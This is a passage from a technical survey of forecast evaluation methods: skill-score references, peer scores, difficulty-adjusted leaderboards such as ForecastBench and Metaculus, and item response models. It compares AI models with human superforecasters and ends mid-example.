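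The reference has to be independent of the forecaster's own answers. A forecaster who says p and believes it expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), so an evaluator might compare the actual score with that expectation to adjust for difficulty automatically. A post in the Metaculus Journal explored this idea and pointed out its flaw, which is that a forecaster who always says 50% expects 0.25 and gets 0.25, matching the expectation perfectly.

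### Two islands with no forecasters

Pooling questions with different base rates distorts skill scores, as it does Murphy's decomposition, by giving forecasters credit for knowing only the usual rates. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where no one can forecast better than by quoting the local climate. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and drew the forecasts at random from that island's climate. The Brier skill score should have been zero, but it was positive, and it rose as the difference between the two climates grew.

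Suppose the temperature exceeds some threshold on 10% of days on one island and 90% of days on the other. The islanders forecast their own island's rate every day, so their expected Brier score on both islands is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An evaluator who pools the data finds that the event happened on half of all days, so the reference forecast is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The islanders' skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

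If the two rates are 50% − d and 50% + d, the false skill is 4d²:

| Event rates on the two islands | Apparent skill |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.04 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.16 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.81 |

The false skill also hides real differences. If a meteorologist cuts the score on both islands from 0.09 to 0.072, she removes 20% of the error left by the local rates. But against the pooled reference, her skill score is 0.71, compared with 0.64 for islanders who know nothing about the day's weather.

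When a benchmark mixes topics, a forecaster can appear skilled just by knowing the usual rate for each topic. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of question: whether a share price will rise (50% "yes"), whether a bill will pass by a deadline (20%), and whether a government will fall this month (2%). Forecasting the pooled base rate of 24% on every question scores 0.182. A forecaster who recognises the kind of question and gives its usual rate scores (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.02)/3 = 0.143, for an apparent skill of 0.21. That is more than any of the Claude models achieved against the base rate in the Polymarket test.

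In general, if class k makes up a share w_k of the questions and has base rate b_k, the score of the pooled base rate b is

b(1 − b) = Σ w_k b_k(1 − b_k) + Σ w_k (b_k − b)².

The first sum is the score from forecasting each class's own rate. The second is the credit a forecaster gets for telling the classes apart.

Li and colleagues used a single base rate as the reference for nine topics, from cryptocurrency to weather. If the topics' own rates typically differed from the overall rate by about 18 percentage points, forecasting each topic's own rate would have improved the score by 0.033, as much as Claude Opus 4.1 did. Some of the models' apparent skill may therefore come from predicting how often each topic's questions resolve "yes". However, the reference was slightly too hard to beat in another respect, because they calculated the base rate from the outcomes, which nobody could have known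 in advance. This matters less, since an error of five percentage points in the rate would worsen the score by only 0.0025.

### Using a base rate for each class

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each class separately if there are enough data. To get a single number, an evaluator can use each class's base rate as the reference for its own questions, then calculate one skill score from the overall average scores of the forecaster and the reference. Alternatively, the evaluator can calculate a skill score for each class and average those. Both methods give the islanders a skill score of zero, but they can give different scores to forecasters who have skill.

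Hamill and Juras illustrate the disagreement with two places where a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance and it stays dry. In one place the base rate is also 5%, so the skill score is 0. In the other it is 25%, so the skill score is 1 − 0.0025/0.0625 = 0.96. The average of the two is 0.48, but the skill score from the combined errors is 0.92, because nearly all of the reference's error comes from the second place. A single ratio for a whole benchmark likewise mostly reflects the classes with the most uncertain outcomes, so someone who cares about rare events needs a separate skill score for them.

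The choice of method matters with real data too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of American forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain, on a scale where random forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 1. The score was about 0.42 when they put the whole country into one calculation, and about 0.28 when they divided the country into six classes by how often such rain falls and averaged the classes' scores.

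Narrower classes make a better reference only if each class has enough questions to estimate its rate. If the evaluator takes the rate from the same n outcomes that are being scored, the reference's expected score is multiplied by 1 − 1/n, which makes the reference look too good. With ten questions in a class, a forecaster who knows the true rate appears to have a skill of about −0.11. With one question, the base rate equals the outcome. Taking the rate from ten earlier questions instead makes the reference's expected score about 10% worse than the true rate's. Long historical records avoid both problems if the rate hasn't changed.

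Question writers can avoid much of this problem by giving every class of question the same base rate. For example, they could ask whether each country's monthly protest count will exceed its own past median, rather than whether it will exceed 100. However, these may not be the questions anyone wanted answered.

### Peer scores

Metaculus's peer score uses the other forecasters on the same question as the reference. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the formula is

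peer score = 100 × average of (ln p − ln p_i) = 100 × (ln p − ln GM),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, p_i is the probability that another forecaster i gave to it, and GM is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities. On every question, the peer scores of all the participants add up to zero.

As in a matched comparison, the subtraction removes the difficulty that all the forecasters share, but the score now depends on who else took part. Suppose a forecaster says 80% and the event happens:

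| Other forecasters | Geometric mean | Peer score for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak field: 40%, 50%, 60% | 49.3% | +48.4 |
| Strong field: 80%, 85%, 90% | 84.9% | −5.9 |

The forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 in both cases. A single terrible forecast can also raise everyone else's score. If nine of ten other forecasters also forecast 80% and the tenth forecasts 0.1%, the lowest value Metaculus allows, an 80% forecast scores +67.

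This does no harm when all the forecasters answer every question, because the field then affects them equally and peer scores rank them exactly as their average logarithmic scores do. It matters when someone compares peer scores from different tournaments or years, because an unchanged bot's score will fall as better bots enter. The crowd's combined forecast has an average peer score of 12.9 on the main Metaculus site, but Metaculus warns that a good score means something different among bots because the competitors' skill level is different.

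A forecaster can also have a positive peer score without beating the crowd. Someone who averages +5 on the main site has beaten the typical participant but is well below the crowd's 12.9.

### Standardised Brier scores

The Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the tournament data that Mellers and colleagues analysed, had to compare volunteers who chose their own questions. They attempted 121 of the 199 questions on average. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised the scores within each question. In the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein set out, a forecaster's daily Brier scores on a question are first averaged, and then

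standardised score = (forecaster's score − mean score on the question) / standard deviation of scores on the question.

The forecaster's overall result is the average of these over the questions they answered, and negative numbers are better. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) uses the same adjustment for the public site Good Judgment Open.

Standardised scores helped to show that forecasting skill lasts. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst volunteers after the first 25 questions closed. On the remaining questions, over two years, the groups still differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Luck on the early questions could not have produced that gap.

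Dividing by the standard deviation gives the scores on every question the same spread. If every forecaster gives an event a probability between 1% and 3% and it doesn't happen, the Brier scores range only from 0.0001 to 0.0009. After standardisation, these trivial differences count as much as the differences produced by large disagreements about a close election.

### Why differences are safer than ratios

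Ratio-based skill scores are unstable when the reference's error is small. Suppose a reference forecast gives a 5% probability on each of 20 questions about rare events, and a forecaster gives 7%. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. The average scores are then 0.0025 for the reference and 0.0049 for the forecaster, which gives the forecaster a skill score of −0.96. If one event happens, the average scores are 0.0475 and 0.0479, and the skill score is −0.01. The difference between the average scores changes by only 0.002, from 0.0024 to 0.0004.

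Ratios can also reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the reference forecast is 10%, the forecaster correctly believes the probability is 30%, and the evaluator calculates a skill score for each question and averages the scores.

| Forecaster's report | Expected skill score | Expected difference, BS_ref − BS |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | −5.48 | +0.040 |
| 10% (copying the reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +0.63 | −0.047 |

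The honest forecaster gets a very poor skill score despite knowing more than the reference. The evaluator divides the forecaster's error by the reference's error, which is 0.01 when the event doesn't happen and 0.81 when it does. Errors on "no" outcomes therefore count 81 times as much, and the best strategy is to say that the event almost certainly won't happen.

Dividing the forecaster's total error by the reference's total error over a whole test almost eliminates this problem, because one outcome hardly changes the reference's total. With 100 questions like the one in the table, the best probability to report is about 29%.

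Standardised Brier scores have the same defect because the standard deviation of the field's scores depends on the outcome. Imagine a large field in which half the forecasters say 5% and half say 15%. The standard deviation of their scores is 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does. A forecaster who correctly believes 10% expects a standardised score of −0.23 from reporting 10% and a much better −0.93 from reporting 1.2%. The Good Judgment Project told its volunteers to minimise their ordinary Brier scores, so they had little reason to exploit this. But an analyst who standardises the scores afterwards may still overrate people who give rare events too low a probability.

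Subtracting the reference's score avoids the problem because the forecaster cannot change that score, and so still does best by reporting honestly. Peer scores are proper for the same reason. Differences can also be used directly in the paired tests and confidence intervals for matched comparisons. But a difference of 0.01 is a large gain on rare events and a small one on events with roughly even odds, so readers also need the reference's score.

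### Giving "yes" and "no" equal weight

Some evaluators worry that a model can score well just by leaning towards "no". Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, when they compared PaLM 2, an older Google model, with an internal prediction market for Google employees. On 78 questions, about a quarter of which resolved "yes", the model had a Brier score of 0.122 and the market 0.133 (lower is better). They then calculated separate Brier scores for the events that happened and those that didn't, and averaged the two. On this weighted Brier score the market did better, with 0.175 to the model's 0.196.

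The weighted score is not proper. When a quarter of the questions resolve "yes", each "yes" counts three times as much as each "no", so forecasters do best by tripling the odds they believe in. Someone who believes 10% should report 25%, and someone who believes 25% should report 50%. A forecaster who reports the base rate of 25% on every question gets a weighted score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Metaculus notes, in explaining how it averages scores over time, that a score stays proper only if the weights are fixed in advance. An evaluator can decide beforehand to count questions about wars five times as much, but can't give a question more weight because the event happened.

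So the market's win on the weighted score is weak evidence that it forecast better, because the weighting favours higher forecasts and the market's average probability was 33%, against 25% for the model. A general lean towards "no" doesn't explain the model's ordinary score, since the best constant forecast would have scored about 0.19. Pratt and colleagues had a better test for bias, which didn't require changing the scoring rule. They reworded each question to ask about the opposite outcome. The model's average probabilities for the two versions added up to 86% instead of 100%, which shows a bias towards low numbers.

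### Choosing a reference

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Whether the forecasts are better than no information at all | Constant 50% |
| Whether the forecaster can distinguish between questions of one kind | Base rate for that kind |
| Whether the forecaster adds anything on a mix of topics | Base rate for each class |
| Whether the forecaster anticipates change | Status quo, with the usual rate of change |
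| Whether the forecaster adds to what the public already knows | Crowd forecast or market price from the same moment |
| Who is best within one field | The other forecasters, through peer scores |

For most claims about AI forecasters, the minimum reference is the base rate for each class of question. A crowd forecast is a useful second reference where one exists, but the evaluator should say whether the AI could see it.

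The evaluator should choose the reference and the classes before the questions resolve, using only data available on the forecast date. The results should include the reference's score and the average difference, with a confidence interval, whether or not they include a skill score. Hamill and Juras also advise scoring the class base rates as if they were a forecaster's answers and confirming that their skill is zero before relying on the results.

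## Adjusting scores when forecasters answered different questions

Forecasters on a leaderboard that runs for years can't all answer the same questions, because new language models come out every few months and human experts may take part only once. Evaluators can still compare them by using everyone's scores to estimate how hard each question was, then subtracting that estimate from their scores. ForecastBench and Metaculus both do this, in different ways.

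Raw scores can mislead when forecasters answered different questions. Metaculus's bots had lower baseline scores in the fourth quarter of 2024 than in the third. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* argues that the bots had improved and attributes the fall to Metaculus deliberately choosing more uncertain questions. Peer scores are much less sensitive to how uncertain the questions are.

Even without a deliberate change, chance differences in question difficulty can hide a real difference in skill. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% to the questions and 0.5% to the models, though the second figure is rough because there were only seven models. Suppose two equally good forecasters answer separate sets of 57 questions from the same pool,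 and scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2/57), or about 0.047. By comparison, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), reported a gap of only 0.020 between superforecasters and the best model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

### Splitting a score into two effects

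ForecastBench's basic tool is a regression with two-way fixed effects, which treats every Brier score as a sum:

score = overall mean + forecaster effect + question effect + error.

The regression estimates the effects by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The evaluator then subtracts the question effect from each score, adds back the average question effect to put all scores on a common scale, and averages each forecaster's results to get their difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

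In the following example, humans answered questions 1 and 2, a new model answered questions 3 and 4, and an older model answered all four.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Raw mean | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Older model | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| New model | – | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
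| Question effect | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.13 | | |

The raw means favour the humans, at 0.10 against the new model's 0.25. But the older model's average error was 0.16 higher on the last two questions, so the regression estimates that those questions were harder. The humans beat the older model by 0.03 and the new model beat it by 0.04, so the new model comes out 0.01 ahead of the humans. The question effects average zero, so adding their average back doesn't change the adjusted scores.

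The numbers in the table fit the equation exactly, whereas real scores leave errors that the regression has to average out. The regression also needs at least one forecaster who answered questions from both sets. Without the older model, the table would not show whether a forecaster was weak or its pair of questions was hard.

A simpler adjustment subtracts the mean score of everyone who answered the question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this to remove the effect of which questions each forecasting system answered. In the example, the humans get −0.015 and the new model gets −0.020, so the new model's lead shrinks to 0.005. If an exact copy of the new model is added, the mean scores on questions 3 and 4 improve, the new model's result becomes −0.013, and the humans take the lead. The regression still puts the new model 0.01 ahead because it accounts for how strong the other forecasters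 are. Subtracting the mean is good enough when nearly all forecasters answer nearly all the questions.

### Dataset questions and market questions

ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The tournament leaderboard, which includes the superforecasters, lets developers use any tools they like. It applies the regression only to dataset questions. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own squared error,

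question difficulty = (market price on the day forecasts are due − outcome)²,

on the reasoning that tournament entrants could have looked up the price.

Suppose the market gives an event 20%, a forecaster gives it 30%, and it happens. The market's error is 0.64 and the forecaster's is 0.49. The leaderboard subtracts the market's error from the forecaster's and adds back the average market error over all market questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026, so the adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 + 0.077 = −0.073. An adjusted score on a single question can therefore be negative, unlike a raw Brier score. Adding the average back also means that someone who always says 50% still scores 0.25 if their questions were of average difficulty.

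The baseline leaderboard tests models with standard prompts and no tools, and uses the regression for both kinds of question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the difficulty estimates published on five consecutive days in August 2026. On the tournament leaderboard, none of the 2,987 estimates for market questions changed, because the market's error is final once a question resolves. All of them changed on the baseline leaderboard, where new scores from any forecaster can alter the regression. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

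Subtracting the market's error from every score before running the regression would not change the regression's ranking. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) shows that the question effects absorb the subtraction completely. The market's error affects the ranking only when it replaces the estimated question effect, as it does on the tournament leaderboard.

Neither method corrects for a forecaster who skips the questions they know least about. ForecastBench therefore requires models to answer at least 95% of the questions and fills in missing forecasts with 50%.

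### Bridging models and stale models

ForecastBench's superforecasters answered questions only once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shared no questions with them, so Bastani and colleagues describe the comparison as fully extrapolated through intermediate models. These models link GPT-4.5 to the superforecasters, just as the older model links the forecasters in the table.

A bridging model has to stay equally good over time, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date because its training data stop at a certain date. Suppose outdated knowledge added 0.02 to the older model's error on questions 3 and 4. Without that extra error it would have scored 0.22 and 0.32, so the new model's real advantage over it is only 0.02. The humans' advantage over it is 0.03, so they are now 0.01 ahead of the new model. The scores in the table are the same whether or not the older model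 got worse, so the regression can't distinguish the two cases. It attributes the older model's decline to harder questions, which makes newer models look better than they are.

A separate reference can expose the problem. Suppose a market scored 0.06, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.30 on the four questions. The older model would then be 0.02 behind the market on the first two and 0.04 behind on the last two, as would happen if stale knowledge had worsened its score by 0.02. But the same pattern would appear if the market had become more accurate.

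ForecastBench reduces this problem by removing models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. However, this means that a longer chain of models is needed to link forecasters from distant rounds. A model first tested in August 2026 came more than two years after the superforecasters' round, so at least three bridging models in sequence are needed to connect the two.

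Errors build up along such a chain. If forecasters at each link share 500 questions and their paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, one link has a standard error of about 0.0045 and four links together have one of about 0.009. Having many models at each stage reduces this random error but doesn't correct for a decline that they all share. If the performance of each of three bridges declines by 0.005 before the next takes over, the adjustment makes the newest model look 0.015 better than it is, which is three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

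Real scores also show how much the choice of bridge can matter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used 200 questions from each of two ForecastBench rounds, held two weeks apart. xAI's Grok 4.20 took part only in the October 2025 round, and Foresight-32B only in the November round. Three of the paper's forecasters answered questions in both rounds, and any of them can serve as the bridge: Cassi AI's system, the paper's own system (BLF), and a simple rule that gives the market price or the base rate. The differences below are in Brier Index points, where higher is better.

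| Bridge | Grok compared with the bridge, October | Foresight compared with the bridge, November | Implied lead for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Market price or base rate | +1.4 | −1.5 | 2.9 |
| BLF | −1.4 | −5.6 | 4.2 |

Grok comes out ahead each time, but its lead is four times as large when BLF is the bridge as when Cassi AI's system is. Two weeks was too short for any of the three to become outdated, so the gap comes from BLF doing much better against the others in November, perhaps by chance. Such swings average out in a regression with hundreds of models but not in one that depends on a few bridges.

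Good Judgment has criticised the human comparison on these grounds. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it calls the comparison extrapolated rather than head-to-head, and in *Not So Fast* (2026) it argues that the extrapolation becomes less reliable every month. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the criticism is fair for dataset questions, where each new generation of models lengthens the chain of comparisons. It is weaker for market questions, because the market's price on the day links the 2024 human forecasts directly to the 2026 model forecasts, though this link depends on the markets being about as accurate in both years. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

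### Tests of the method

A simulation can test the adjustment because the researchers set each imaginary forecaster's skill. They give the forecasters different questions, score the forecasts by several methods, and check which method ranks the forecasters closest to their true order of skill. Dominus reports that the institute's methodology paper compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

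| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score (a difference, not a ratio) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Among 20 forecasters, a correlation of 0.64 means that ranks are typically off by about 4.9 places, and a correlation of 0.91 means they are off by about 2.4. The adjustment therefore roughly halves the error, but the remaining error is still too large to tell who is first when the leaders are close.

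The institute's scenarios included question sets on which the market's error was an unusually poor or unusually good guide to the forecasters' errors. This usefully tests the main assumption behind the market adjustment. But a simulation can reveal only the problems that its designers put into it. For example, if the simulated forecasters keep the same skill throughout, the simulation doesn't test the effect of stale bridges.

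The institute also studied how long a new model's ranking takes to settle, and it now waits 50 days before adding a model to the leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, so its scores were due to appear on 20 October. According to Dominus, the correlation used to measure the stability of market-question rankings levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days stay there.

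These early scores come only from questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench asks for forecasts from a week to years ahead, and one of its market questions was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. If a model is better at short-range forecasts than at long-range ones, its first published score will be too good, and subtracting the average difficulty of the short-range questions will not correct it.

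### Is a hard question equally hard for everyone?

The adjustment assumes that a question adds the same amount to every forecaster's error. This is false for someone who always forecasts 50%, because their error is 0.25 on every question. On a set of hard market questions with an average market error of 0.15, this person's adjusted score is 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.077 = 0.177, or 58 on the Brier Index. On an easy set with an average market error of 0.03, their equally uninformed forecasts get an adjusted score of 0.297, or about 46.

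Dominus tested the assumption on 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts. On questions where the market's error was higher, the average forecaster's error was higher by only 67% as much. The adjustment subtracts the market's full increase, so it gives too much credit for hard questions. If a set's average market error is 0.03 above normal, the average forecaster's error should be only about 0.02 above normal, so subtracting 0.03 gives about 0.01 of undeserved credit.

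Part of this comes from luck, because a forecaster less confident than the market loses less when the market turns out to be wrong. Dominus therefore also grouped the questions by how close the market price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%, and the extreme groups differed by 0.035. The algebra from the matched comparison explains why. If the market price is the true probability, a forecaster who says 50% scores the same as a market at 50%, but is expected to score (0.50 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20 worse than a market at 5%.

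The bias is smaller among strong forecasters. For the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it, the difference between the extreme groups was only 0.013. Dominus used these entries to estimate how the superforecasters would have scored on the usual mix of market questions. This adjustment raised their advantage over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so this kind of unequal difficulty hardly affects the comparison between the superforecasters and the best AI systems. It matters more for weak models that answered unusual sets of questions.

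Dominus's test doesn't cover differences in subject knowledge. It also doesn't cover dataset questions, whose difficulty is estimated by the regression. The institute runs its own models without access to news. If questions in later rounds depended more on recent news, these models would do worse, and the regression would count some of that decline as general difficulty. Systems that can search the web would then get extra credit for answering questions that were not especially hard for them.

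An evaluator can check for such problems by comparing forecasters within groups of similar questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* sorts questions by how uncertain the average forecast was and by how much the systems disagreed, then reports adjusted errors for each group. If one system leads by a similar amount in every group, the mix of questions makes little difference to the comparison. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* also recommends that benchmarks report scores by question type instead of one total.

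The evaluator can also test the adjustment more directly by taking two forecasters who answered many of the same questions, removing one forecaster's answers to half of those questions and the other's answers to the other half, and then running the adjustment. The result should agree with a direct comparison on all the shared questions, within the expected random error. If it doesn't, the adjustment isn't reliable enough for forecasters who share no questions. Item response models can relax the assumption by allowing some questions to separate good and bad forecasters more strongly than others.

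### The Brier Index and its moving scale

In March 2026, ForecastBench began publishing adjusted scores on the Brier Index scale. It puts the average adjusted Brier score into the usual formula, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after replacing any negative average with zero. The superforecasters' overall index at the time was 70.6. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that someone would get this score by giving a 70.6% probability to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. It does not mean 70.6% of the forecasts were right.

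The Forecasting Research Institute has conceded that the index is not strictly proper. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant or adding a constant keeps it proper, but taking a square root can change which forecast has the best expected score. The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. Someone who believes that each of 100 independent events is 70% likely would get the best expected score by forecasting about 70.2%, so the flaw has little practical importance for ForecastBench.

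Because of the square root, it also matters whether Brier scores are averaged before or after they are converted to index values. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, while another has 0.09 and 0.1024. The second has the better overall Brier score, 0.096 against 0.100. But the first has index values of 80 and 60 and the second has 70 and 68, so averaging the index values puts the first ahead, 70 to 69.

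ForecastBench's published figures are consistent with the safer order of averaging the Brier scores before converting them to the index. In April 2026, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and 63.9 on dataset questions. Converting these to Brier scores, averaging them and converting the result back gives the published overall score of 70.9, whereas averaging the two index values directly would give 72.1. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* averages the index values directly, which gives its own system 73.3, compared with about 71.2 by ForecastBench's method. The paper's figures are also unadjusted, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

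Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the scale. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' results to estimate when the models would match the superforecasters. They got March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. By July 2026, the institute had already concluded that parity was likely.

More seriously, the published index can change even when the forecasts do not. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average market error that ForecastBench adds back.

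| Superforecasters on market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their error minus the market's error | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Average market error, added back | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Adjusted Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The average market error rose by 37% in four months as more questions resolved. Those questions may have been harder or had more surprising outcomes. The change lowered everyone's index on market questions, so rankings on any one day were unaffected, but scores from different days are not comparable. In August, the best Cassi AI system scored 76.6 on market questions, 1 point ahead of the superforecasters on that day's leaderboard. Comparing its score with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would wrongly suggest that the humans were well ahead.

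Gaps between forecasters change too, because the index uses a square root. The superforecasters' advantage over the market price was 4.0 index points in April and 3.3 in August. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score before adding back the average. That score stays at −0.017. ForecastBench could also keep the index and add back the same constant every time.

### Metaculus's model leaderboard

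In February 2026, Metaculus announced a continuous leaderboard for the models it runs with a fixed prompt and, usually, a news search service. It compares the models in pairs on the questions both answered, using the same kind of head-to-head score as the contests between Pros and bots. Metaculus then uses these results to give each model one skill score, with GPT-4o set at 0.

This method finds skill scores whose differences match the head-to-head results as closely as possible. If model A beats model B by 5 points on their shared questions, and B beats C by 3 on theirs, then A should be about 8 points above C, even if A and C share no questions. The method is closely related to ForecastBench's regression. Fitting the skill scores by least squares, with every pair counted equally, gives the same result as a two-way regression that weights each question by the number of models that answered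 it.

| | ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard | Metaculus's model leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| Correction for difficulty | Market's error for market questions, regression for dataset questions | Other forecasters' scores on the same questions |
| Fixed point of the scale | None, because the average market error moves | GPT-4o, at 0 |
| Limit on stale models | Removed from the difficulty estimate a year after training cutoff | Forecasts count for a year after the model's first one |
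| Human forecasters | Superforecasters, July 2024 | Pros and the Metaculus community, every season |
| Question formats | Yes-or-no | Yes-or-no, numeric and multiple-choice |

Metaculus's scale has an advantage over the Brier Index because changing its zero point would not change the gaps between models' scores. On yes-or-no questions, a 5-point lead also means the same thing at any date.

However, Metaculus also needs bridging models. Its GPT-4o bot began forecasting in the third quarter of 2024, and its forecasts stopped counting after a year, in 2025. Models released in 2026 are therefore linked to it only through other models. Metaculus's one-year limit is also looser than ForecastBench's, because a model released eight months after its training cutoff can count until it is 20 months out of date. Access to news reduces the harm from outdated training data, but probably doesn't remove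 it.

Metaculus's approach is strongest for comparing AI models with people. Its Pros answer around 100 tournament questions each season, and the wider community forecasts many of the others, so Metaculus can compare new models with people on the same questions, without a chain of comparisons back to 2024. It calculates the human baselines from all the questions that both people and bots have answered since its first AI model began forecasting, and these baselines can change as it adds data.

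Metaculus' leaderboard and its contests between Pros and bots measure different things. In an early snapshot from Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a skill score of 19.54, against 22.38 for the community and 36.00 for the Pros. This 16-point gap to the Pros isn't directly comparable with the near tie in Wilson's summer 2026 results. The snapshot compares single models using a simple prompt with a human baseline that covers several seasons, while the contest used the combined forecasts of the ten best bots, many of them with elaborate custom software, in one season with newer models.

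## Item response models of forecasting skill

Item response models estimate how difficult each question is and, unlike two-way fixed effects, how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones (its discrimination). Questions with high discrimination count for more in the estimate of a forecaster's skill.

### From exams to forecasts

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who answered different questions. In its most common form, the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

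P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), which applies such a model to a physics test, describes it as a competition between proficiency and difficulty. When the two are equal, the student has a 50% chance.

Discrimination determines how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If two students with abilities of 1 and −1 answer a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, their chances of answering correctly are 62% and 38%. With a discrimination of 2, they are 88% and 12%, so an examiner learns far more from the answers. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination.

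A question's difficulty also has to suit the student. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which applies these models to AI benchmarks, measures a test's precision by adding up the information from each question. In the logistic model, each question's information is a²P(1 − P). For a question with a discrimination of 1, this is 0.25 when the student's ability matches the difficulty, but only 0.045 when the ability is three units higher.

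If the model fits, a student's estimated ability doesn't depend on which questions they answered, apart from random error. This property attracted forecasting researchers because their volunteers choose their own questions.

Unlike an exam answer, a 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong. Scoring it as one or the other would ignore the forecaster's confidence, so item response models of forecasting use a more detailed measure, such as the probability itself, the Brier score or the size of a numerical error.

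### How the weights work

The simplest version for forecasts is

response = difficulty + discrimination × ability + noise,

where the response is any measure on which higher is better. (A larger difficulty term therefore means an easier question.) Suppose a forecaster answers two questions and the noise has the same variance on both.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1.5 |
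| Response minus difficulty term | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Implied ability | 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 | 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 |

Averaging the two implied abilities gives 1.2. The better estimate comes from least squares, which weights each response by the question's discrimination:

ability = (0.5 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.6) / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.4/2.5 = 0.56.

The result is close to 0.4 because the second question provides much better evidence. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the noise in the first question's implied ability, while dividing by 1.5 reduces the noise in the second's by a third. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1.05 for the simple average and 0.63 for the weighted estimate.

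Most forecasting versions also assume in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This pulls every estimate towards the average. With a noise variance of 1, the estimate in the example falls from 0.56 to 1.4/3.5 = 0.40. The pull weakens as a forecaster answers more questions, so a strong new AI model with few resolved forecasts will look closer to average than it is.

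### A model in which questions get easier

In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues analysed forecasts that the Good Judgment Project collected between September 2011 and April 2013. To limit missing data, they selected 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions that each had two possible answers.

They took the probability each person gave to the actual outcome and converted it to the probit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Their model is

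y_ij = b0_j + (b1_j − b0_j) × e^(−b2 × t_ij) + λ_j θ_i + e_ij.

Here y_ij is forecaster i's converted forecast on question j, and t_ij is the number of days before the question resolves. The question's easiness is b0_j long before it resolves and b1_j at the end, and b2 sets how fast easiness changes from one to the other. Forecaster i's ability is θ_i, and λ_j is how much ability matters on question j. The noise e_ij has a different variance for each question, and dividing λ_j by the noise's standard deviation gives the question's discrimination.

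For example, suppose b0 is 0.2, b1 is 1.2, b2 is 0.03 and λ is 0.4. The model then predicts these probabilities for the actual outcome:

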